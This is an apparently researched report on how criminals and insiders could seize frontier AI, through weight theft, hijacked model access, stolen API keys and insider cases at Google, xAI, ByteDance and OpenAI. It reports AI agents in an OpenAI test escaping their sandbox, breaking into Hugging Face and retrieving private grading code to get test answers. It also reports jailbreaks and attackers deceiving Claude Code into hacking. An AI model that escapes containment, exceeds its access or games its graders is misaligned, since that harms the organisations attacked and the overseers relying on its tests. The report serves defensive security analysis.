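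In all three known incidents, the weights were outside the developer's guarded storage. Researchers held the copies of LLaMA, a customer held Mistral's model, and a service company held the unfinished models at Fireworks. Developers of closed models also place copies with others, for example when a cloud company runs a model for its own customers. A thief would presumably look for the least protected copy, so the weights are only as secure as that copy.

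### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards removed. Its agents escaped from the closed test environment onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

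Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with the public models on its platform. Its staff investigated the attack with an open-weight model on their own machines, so they did not have to send any of the stolen credentials outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's account that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. RAND lists research systems among the five settings where weights need protection.

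OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents also got into the systems of other outside organisations. A better sealed test environment would have helped, as would a rule to pause the test after the first escape until someone has explained it.

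The incident shows that agents can break into a major AI company without human direction, which makes RAND's classes harder to apply. It does not show that a group could steal a closed model in this way. The agents were not looking for weights, and Hugging Face exists mainly to share models, so its defences are a poor guide to those around a closed model.

RAND measured attackers by people, time and money, and said its scores described what was feasible in 2024. A gang of ten with a capable model can now do the software work of a much larger team. The best criminals have probably moved some way from OC3 towards OC4 in that kind of work. Other differences between the classes remain, because hundreds of AI agents do not give a gang legal protection, the power to intercept a country's communications, or trained spies to place inside a company. Defenders can also use the same models to find their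 own weaknesses before attackers do. On balance, SL3 probably gives a smaller margin of protection against criminals than RAND's experts expected, at least where the attack is purely digital.

### How long a limit on outgoing data delays a thief

Weights have one property that helps their owner, which is their size. An intruder who reaches them still has to move a very large file out of the building, and a company can slow that down by limiting how much data may leave its servers. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte:

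1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

If the servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a complete copy takes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 100 days

A thief can shorten this delay by compressing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. Fourfold compression reduces the file to 250 gigabytes and the delay to 25 days. Compression usually weakens the model somewhat, and fourfold compression may weaken it considerably, but the leaked copy of Mistral's model was compressed and still impressed the people who tried it.

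The daily limit slows the theft but does not prevent it. The company has 25 to 100 days to notice, which helps much only if somebody is watching. Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who stole uranium from the Luch institute, kept each theft within the losses that the plant's accounts allowed, and a patient intruder could likewise stay below a daily limit. A company therefore also has to add up the data that leaves over weeks and check where it went.

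Choosing the number is difficult because a closed model earns its money by sending out data. A word fragment of text takes up about 4 bytes. If 100 million customers each receive 2,500 fragments a day, or nearly 1,900 words, the answers alone come to:

100 million × 2,500 × 4 bytes = 1,000 gigabytes per day

A limit of 10 gigabytes a day for the whole service would shut it down, while a limit of 1,000 gigabytes a day would be enough to send out an entire copy of the model daily. The company can avoid both problems by limiting each server separately. If it spreads the same traffic evenly over 10,000 servers, each needs to send only 0.1 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls one of them would need 10,000 days to take an uncompressed copy. A thief who controls 100 servers and takes a different part of the file from each would need only 100 days.

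This helps to explain what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some thought such limits were an extremely useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculations support the first view where a company can set limits for each server and few machines have any reason to send out large files, but they support the second in a research department whose staff move large files all day.

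RAND includes limits built into hardware at SL4, one level above the level meant for criminals. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software. Neither kind of limit stops an employee from walking out with a copy, since a 1,000-gigabyte drive fits in a pocket. Without a limit, the size of the weights offers little protection. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 1,000 gigabytes of data from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022.

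### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

Limiting outgoing data would not protect a secret that fits into a sentence. In RAND's July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can concern the main training run, the later refinement of a model, or the way it runs afterwards. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its central idea fits in a few lines, and experts at the study's workshop said that someone could give away an idea of that kind in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

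A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use them without reading them. It cannot protect know-how this way, because researchers have to understand an idea to work with it. The same idea may exist in code, planning documents, meeting presentations and the memories of former employees. Outsiders can sometimes work it out from how the finished model behaves.

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Six are specific to know-how, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, reading over their shoulders, and exploiting what former employees know. The 20 experts the researchers consulted rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, the amateurs, because they depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords or careless settings. The experts worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely without meaning any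 harm. A newer worry is AI tools inside a company, such as a coding assistant that can read all the company's files and may reveal one team's secrets to another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete set. The second level limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third, which should stop criminals and insiders, adds formal compartments with lists of who may access them. The fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments, and at the fifth nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

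The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and stolen details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Know-how may therefore be the easier thing to steal, but it is usually less use to a terrorist or criminal. Weights work as soon as the thief has computers to run them on. A training method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and then it can improve one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year that is a gain of:

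2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times

A rival company could profit greatly from a year of such progress. Most militant groups could not use it, but they might sell it to someone who could.

The exception is knowledge about refining a finished model or getting better results from it. These methods are often cheap, and according to the study, small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models they have downloaded. A gang that learned how a leading company had made its model good at hacking could try the same methods on an open-weight model. This would combine seizing and building, and it might take much less effort than breaking into the servers holding the closed model.

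### How far weights resemble weapons-usable material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposals for keeping advanced AI away from terrorists on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It compares AI chips with fissile material because governments can count and track both, and it also recommends that companies guard weights against theft. Comparing the weights themselves with highly enriched uranium extends the analogy.

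The comparison with nuclear material holds in one important respect: both cost far more to make than to steal. An OC3 operation costs at most $1 million by definition, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so a gang could fail a hundred times and still spend less than the developer. Smirnov needed only his job and some small containers to take home highly enriched uranium, which no terrorist group has ever been able to make.

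But a thief can copy weights without any loss, so a single stolen model file can supply every group that wants it, as the LLaMA leak showed. Smirnov's uranium was too little for a bomb, and only one buyer could have used it. Once one theft of a model's weights succeeds, later thefts may make little difference.

A thief has to be present to steal uranium, which is one reason insiders carried out nearly all the known thefts. A hacker can try to steal weights while based in a country that will not extradite anyone, and can try again after a failure, so insiders may not dominate thefts of weights to the same extent. The few cases so far are mixed, since someone with authorised access leaked Mistral's model and outsiders broke into Fireworks.

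The difference between uranium and weights is even greater after a theft. Police seized Smirnov's uranium and could weigh it to check that they had all of it. If they arrest someone who has stolen weights, they can seize every computer in the house and still not know whether another copy exists. Border checks are a last, though unreliable, defence against nuclear smuggling, but there is no real equivalent for weights once they are outside the company. This strengthens the case for protecting weights at the source, as experts already favour for uranium.

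Stolen weights are less dangerous than this suggests, partly because they are useless without computers to run them, which a lone extremist would find harder to get than a ransomware gang would. Turning stolen uranium into a bomb is still harder, because a thief can't rent a finished bomb design and the people to build it the way they can rent computers.

Stolen weights also lose their value as AI models improve. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, whereas a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until open models catch up, usually within months. If developers agreed to leave some dangerous ability out of open models, for instance in biology, a stolen model with that ability would stay valuable for much longer.

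Guards at a uranium store have to prevent theft for as long as the material exists. An AI company has to protect each model for a much shorter time, but it has to start again with every new model.

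## Using a restricted model without permission, as with Claude Mythos Preview

An AI company can keep its weights safe and still lose control over who uses its model, because customers, contractors and cloud companies all need a way to send the model requests. A hijacker exploits that access without stealing the weights. The best-known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted Anthropic model that an open model nearly matched five months later.

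### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning.

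Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners among the defenders who received early access, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations with early access that build or maintain critical software. The defenders could send requests to the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

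A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, on 21 April, based on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group met in a private online forum, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used a vendor's access to reach the model. The Next Web adds that the forum collects information about unreleased AI models.

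Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). It also said it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no damage to its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm when the access began, how many people had it or what they did with it.

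*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April and reported no other concerns about access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin for public agencies. If Bloomberg's source was right about when the access began, it lasted between two and three weeks. The bulletin puts the number of users at three, but it misdates the launch by a week, so the number may also be unreliable.

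The group reportedly used the model regularly and harmlessly. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions test projects such as simple websites. The members reportedly described themselves as curious, and SiliconANGLE reports that they stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid detection. All of this comes from Bloomberg's reporting, and people who use a model without permission have an obvious reason to call their use harmless. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

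Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes the model as leaked. The group could use Mythos Preview only while the vendor's access worked.

### How little the group needed

The group did not need a large budget or exceptional skill. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a briefing from a security research firm, attributes the access to ordinary, well-known techniques and to the persistent risk from vendors and contractors. RAND's security levels would have made little difference, since they protect the model's weights, which the group did not take.

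David Lindner, the head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. Suppose that 3,000 people have access and that each has one chance in 1,000 of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

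1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The calculation supports Lindner's general point, but the partners do not seem to have caused this incident. The group got in through a vendor working for Anthropic, so having fewer partners would not have kept it out, though stricter limits on which models the vendor's staff could access might have.

Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum had got in, China must have done so already, but this is a guess. The forum had a member who worked for a contractor, and its success is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service had tried or achieved.

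The delay in stopping the group is more worrying than the first day's access. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of unauthorised access, and no public evidence shows that the company noticed the group before Bloomberg did. The group had two weeks with a model that can produce a working attack overnight. A criminal gang with the same access could have asked for attacks on the first evening and kept the results.

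### Why hijacking is cheaper than theft but gives less

A thief who wants a leading model's weights has to move a very large file past any limits the company has set on outgoing data. Someone who hijacks an account only has to send questions and receive answers, as any customer does, so those limits offer no protection. The hijacker also doesn't need any computers to run the model, and the account's owner pays the bill. Unlike stolen weights, the account may also give access to the next model when it comes out.

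In return, the hijacker has to accept the owner's controls, including filters on requests and answers that a thief with the weights would escape. The developer or the account holder can also record every request. These records seem to have limited what the Mythos group gained, if its members did avoid hacking tasks for fear of detection. But the records did not lead anyone to stop the group for two weeks, so logging may deter some misuse even when it does not alert anyone.

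Most importantly, the owner can cut off access. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes how the White House went further in June 2026 and had Anthropic's Mythos model shut down after a warning from Amazon, which had discovered a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Fortune cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. A shutdown stops anyone who depends on the hosted model, but it would not have affected a stolen copy running on a criminal's own machines.

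How much a cut-off helps depends on the attacker's task. Suppose the owner has a 10 percent chance each day of noticing a hijacker and closing the account. The chances that the account survives long enough are:

task that takes one day: 0.9 = 90 percent

task that takes 30 days: 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 percent

An attacker who wants a model to find one flaw can therefore probably finish before the account closes, and the resulting attack program will keep working until somebody repairs the flaw. If the attacker needs the model to guide a long intrusion, they will probably lose access partway through, so hijacked access is a much poorer substitute for stolen weights in that case.

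Filters have a similar weakness. A partner may need the model to search its own software for flaws, so the developer cannot block all such searches on that partner's account. Anyone who hijacks the account can then use the model for the same kind of search. Filters are therefore likely to offer the least protection on the accounts most worth hijacking.

### The trade in stolen accounts

Most programs that use an AI service log in with a key, a long password stored on the customer's computers. Anyone with a copy of the key can usually send requests at the customer's expense. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) behind most AI services. A hijacker who loses one account can switch to another, and criminals buy and sell replacements.

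Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such keys. Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in 2026, at banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies on three continents. Greig reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before they revoked access. Some criminals now specialise in breaking in, then hand the access over to others who resell it.

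At the $85 or so that AISI's long simulated attack cost with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, one day of the fraud that Google describes could pay for a great deal of hacking:

$100,000 ÷ $85 ≈ 1,200 attacks

That is an upper limit on the danger, because nobody has shown that hacking accounts for most of the use. Google says the people behind the trade are motivated by money, and many of their customers may simply want cheap access to a good model. The resellers that supply Chinese companies with accounts for distillation serve a similar demand.

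In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused one such business, a network it later called Storm-2139, of collecting customers' exposed login details for Microsoft's AI service, bypassing its safeguards and selling the access. Buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme. The case shows that hijackers sometimes bypass a service's filters as well as avoid paying for it, though making a forbidden image is far easier than carrying out an intrusion.

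Companies that run AI models for others are attractive targets because one break-in can yield many customers' keys. Fireworks AI, one such company, was broken into twice in October 2026. In the first break-in, criminals took customers' keys and billing information. In the second, intruders ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines, which exposed more customer data.

The harm spread beyond Fireworks' direct customers. The workplace software company Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify how its customers used AI. Greig reports that Notion learned of the incident on 2 November and disconnected its systems. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that the intruders might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers. Fireworks has not said how many working AI keys the intruders obtained, so the break-ins show that this supply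 exists but not how large it is.

In a campaign reported in December, an attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, according to *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026). The security company CloudSEK discovered this by getting into part of the attacker's infrastructure and recovering a log. The log covered only ten days, and Cimpanu thinks the campaign is probably still going on.

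The attacker looked for keys to AI services, cloud accounts, databases and cryptocurrency wallets, then tested which ones still worked. The CloudSEK figures that Cimpanu gives do not include a separate total for AI keys. The intrusions relied on a flaw in common web software. The software's makers had disclosed the flaw a year earlier, and installing the update would have fixed it.

AI now helps criminals collect such keys. CloudSEK identified six AI tools in the campaign, each with its own role. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google investigated an earlier case in which attackers turned an AI coding chatbot into a team of agents that compromised thousands of login details in under six hours. A gang could in principle use stolen AI accounts to steal more of them, although neither report establishes that the attackers did so.

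Companies often fail to notice that someone is copying their keys. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted unique links and passwords in about two million requests to AI services and waited for someone to use them. Each link or password appeared in only one place, so its use revealed where the leak was. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been copying customers' requests inside three companies that host AI models, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

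Within hours of stealing some of the planted keys to Amazon's cloud, the thief tested them and tried to create new keys for Amazon's AI service, Bedrock. This is direct evidence that thieves want AI access. It also suggests that a company could catch them cheaply by leaving a few keys where an intruder will find them but no employee has reason to use them, and investigating as soon as anyone does.

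The large numbers in these cases are better evidence about ordinary models than restricted ones, because most stolen keys open services that anyone can pay for. Only a small number of organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so a random haul of keys would seldom include one of theirs. But criminals who sort their keys by what each one opens would soon notice such a key, and several partners could reach the model through ordinary cloud services. Stolen keys therefore make it easy to replace a lost account for a model on general sale, but replacing one for a restricted model is much harder.

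### When an ordinary account is enough

Attackers have little need to hijack a model if they can do what they want with one on general sale. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

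Claude did much of the work that would normally take a team. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and chose which files to copy. It studied the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anyone could buy access to Claude Code and Anthropic mentioned no stolen logins, so the criminal appears to have used ordinary accounts.

Anthropic stopped the use of its model by closing the accounts. It also built an automated tool to recognise similar activity and gave the authorities technical details of the attacks. Closing the accounts shows the advantage of a hosted model, because nobody could have cut off access to a stolen copy this way. But these measures came too late for the 17 organisations, and closing an account does not recover stolen data.

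Filters alone did not prevent a second campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, because the attackers told Claude Code that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. They used it against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and closed accounts as it identified them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the deception required no state resources. The attackers had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

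Such misuse is no longer rare. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have also become much better at hacking since 2025, although their safeguards are supposed to keep criminals from using that ability.

These cases weaken the claim that seizing a model is the main danger, because a customer who misuses a paid account has neither built a model nor seized one. On the public record, the extortionist with apparently ordinary accounts did far more harm than the group that used Mythos Preview without permission. The difference partly reflects their aims, since the Mythos group had a much stronger model but reportedly used it to build websites. Still, the extortion case shows that a determined criminal could do serious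 damage without a restricted model.

Hijacking is the only way for an attacker to use a restricted model without having either permission or the weights. It also lets the attacker avoid the bill and hide behind the victim's name, whereas a paid account can leave a payment trail. If developers respond to misuse by checking customers' identities more strictly, some attackers will probably move from paid accounts to stolen ones, whose owners have already passed the checks.

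## Insiders at AI companies

Employees of an AI company have already passed its identity checks, and some can access things that no customer account can. Martin and Mercer (2025) explain in *I'm Sorry Dave* that insiders can do more harm than outsiders because their employer trusts them, they have legitimate access to valuable things, they know how its security works, and some have authority over other staff. Martin and Mercer think the most harm could come from insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. Nobody has proved a link to such a group in any of the four best-documented cases at AI companies.

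### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains its large AI models, so he could read confidential documents about the chips and the programs that run them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying such documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 files by 2 May 2023.

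The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists no model weights among them. Ding wanted the material for business. In June 2022 a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and by the following May he had founded his own company. One of his company's documents mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

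Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and software that monitored data leaving its network. Ding got past that software by changing the format of the documents before he uploaded them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, so he appeared to be at work.

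Google did catch a later upload that Ding made on about 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files. Prosecutors showed at trial that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

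On 29 December Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing a month earlier. It locked his laptop, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads. The first had gone unnoticed for 19 months, although Google had the records all along. If Google had searched those records when it caught the December upload, it would have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, before he could download the files.

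In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On the evidence the court accepted, Ding was therefore a non-state actor.

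The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that the judge also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

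### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about other subjects.

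Users noticed the same day. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said the change was unauthorised and that somebody had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

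xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, according to its statement in IT-Online. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources. A company that had just had that warning could have made its review process harder to bypass.

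xAI's statement named nobody, so outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. If its account is right, this is a clear case of subverting an AI system. The person needed neither money nor knowledge of how to train a model, and a few sentences affected Grok's answers across a whole social network. The change lasted only hours because its effects were public and bizarre. A subtler instruction, such as one to praise a particular company, might have lasted for months. Publishing the prompts would expose such an instruction only if the published version was the one in use.

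### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million. There had been rumours on social media of a similar sum and thousands of affected chips, but ByteDance denied that the damage was so extensive, according to eWeek.

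According to ByteDance, its intern Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student, was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. In June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to disrupt the training runs of one of the team's research projects. Marketing-Interactive reports that this wasted resources and that ByteDance ended his internship. The company said its official projects and other business were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

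ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much. The company said that Tian did not seem to recognise what he had done wrong and that it wanted to deter others. The claim is about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million, which suggests that the rumour was exaggerated, although a company might also claim less than it lost when suing a student who could never pay. The lawsuit does not prove ByteDance's allegations.

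A person who can alter training code might be able to change what a model learns, for example by adding a hidden behaviour. If the training run finishes normally, the change may not attract the attention that repeated failures would. Destroying the run, by contrast, gives the attacker no dangerous capability.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company traced it to one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and dismissed him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

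ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations against Alfozan. He had no permission to use the room, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed him near it about six times in September. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also allegedly used an office program to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and left an unattended bag in another room containing his identification and a second recorder. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

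The criminal complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), his lawyer wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume the investigation was over. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that prosecutors asked the next day for his return to custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. If he was acting for a government, he was not a non-state actor, but no court has ruled on that question or on his guilt.

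### What access gave the insiders

| Case | Kind of act | What the insider gained | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Taking know-how | Designs for chips and data-centre software | 19 months |
| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | Trying to take know-how | Possibly some recordings | A few days |
| Unnamed person at xAI | Altering a live system | Control over some of Grok's answers | Hours |
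| Tian at ByteDance (alleged) | Damaging training | Nothing beyond the damage | At most three months |

None of these people needed a large budget or advanced hacking skills. Ding's job gave him access to Google's documents and taught him which were worth taking, while an outsider would have had to break into the network and then work out which of the countless documents mattered. Whoever changed Grok's prompt apparently knew where it was and how to get around the review. Tian worked on the team whose training runs he allegedly disrupted, and Alfozan could walk into the building.

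Their access also had limits. Alfozan was not allowed in the conference room, and Ding needed a colleague's help to hide his absence. Both went beyond what their jobs permitted, which gave their employers a chance to notice. The person who changed Grok's prompt also got around a rule, but apparently nothing enforced it. Software that blocked changes until a second person approved them would probably have prevented that incident.

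### What this means for terrorists

Nobody has shown that any of these insiders took the weights of a frontier model or was a terrorist. As far as anyone knows, their motives were ordinary. Ding wanted to start a company, and Tian allegedly had a grievance about resources. Nuclear insiders such as Smirnov also acted for personal reasons, as did the anthrax scientist Bruce Ivins, according to the Justice Department.

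Most of what these insiders took or damaged would be useless to a terrorist. Ding's documents could help only someone who could afford to build a supercomputer, and a spoiled training run helps nobody except perhaps a competitor. The cases therefore support one part of the claim about seizing AI, that an insider can get past expensive defences cheaply. They do not show an insider giving a dangerous capability to a violent group.

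Few AI company employees would knowingly help terrorists. But an insider might sell a model's weights to a buyer who pretends to represent a competitor, or give in to threats against a relative. An insider could also publish the weights without meaning any harm, as the person who leaked Mistral's model seems to have done, and then any terrorist could download them.

Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND carried out the 2024 study of weight theft, thinks companies trust too many people. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that no head of a leading AI company could find 50 employees and be at least 98 percent confident that each would not steal the weights. Even if 50 such people existed, giving all of them full access would make the chance of at least one theft:

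1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The 98 percent figure is only illustrative, and it may be too pessimistic, since no such theft from a leading company is publicly known. But the formula shows how much a company gains by giving fewer people access. With 10 people instead of 50, the chance of theft falls to about 18 percent. If all 50 keep access but copying requires two people to cooperate, the chance that the group includes at least two thieves is about 26 percent, and they would still have to find each other.

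### Why the known cases may mislead

The insiders who get caught may be the careless ones. Ding pitched his company at a public event while still working for Google, and the judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to discover it. An insider who took the same files, kept quiet and stayed in the job might never have been caught.

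Suppose half of all dishonest insiders are careless, and companies catch 80 percent of the careless ones but only 20 percent of the careful ones. Careless people would then make up 80 percent of the known cases and 20 percent of the unknown ones. Anyone who judged dishonest insiders by the known cases would underestimate their skill and overestimate the chance of catching them.

Some acts are also more likely than others to become known. Anyone can notice tampering that makes a chatbot talk about genocide, but copying a file may go unnoticed. Companies also choose what to disclose. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. If a company catches an employee copying files and settles the matter privately, the case does not enter the public record.

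This means we can't infer from four cases how often insiders misuse their access, or whether any insider has already taken weights, though it doesn't prove that careful thieves exist.

### Why AI companies are particularly exposed

AI researchers need broader access to a model than customers, who only need its answers. Researchers may have to retrain the model, examine its internal workings or move large files between servers. Know-how is spread even more widely than this access, and the alleged bugging of an OpenAI meeting room would have exploited that.

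AI companies also keep internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards. A new model has few safeguards until late in its development. Even after the safeguards are added, testers need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to find out what an attacker could do after removing them. OpenAI used such versions in its July 2026 hacking test, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

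An employee who can use one of these internal models has much of what a weight thief wants, without moving an enormous file. The employee may also have access months before the public does, when the model is furthest ahead of open models. The company can still record the requests and cut off access, as it can with a hijacked account. But an employee who asks a few questions about software flaws may look exactly like a tester. Companies should monitor the use of internal models at least as closely as they monitor customers, and give access to the unsafeguarded ones only to people who test them.

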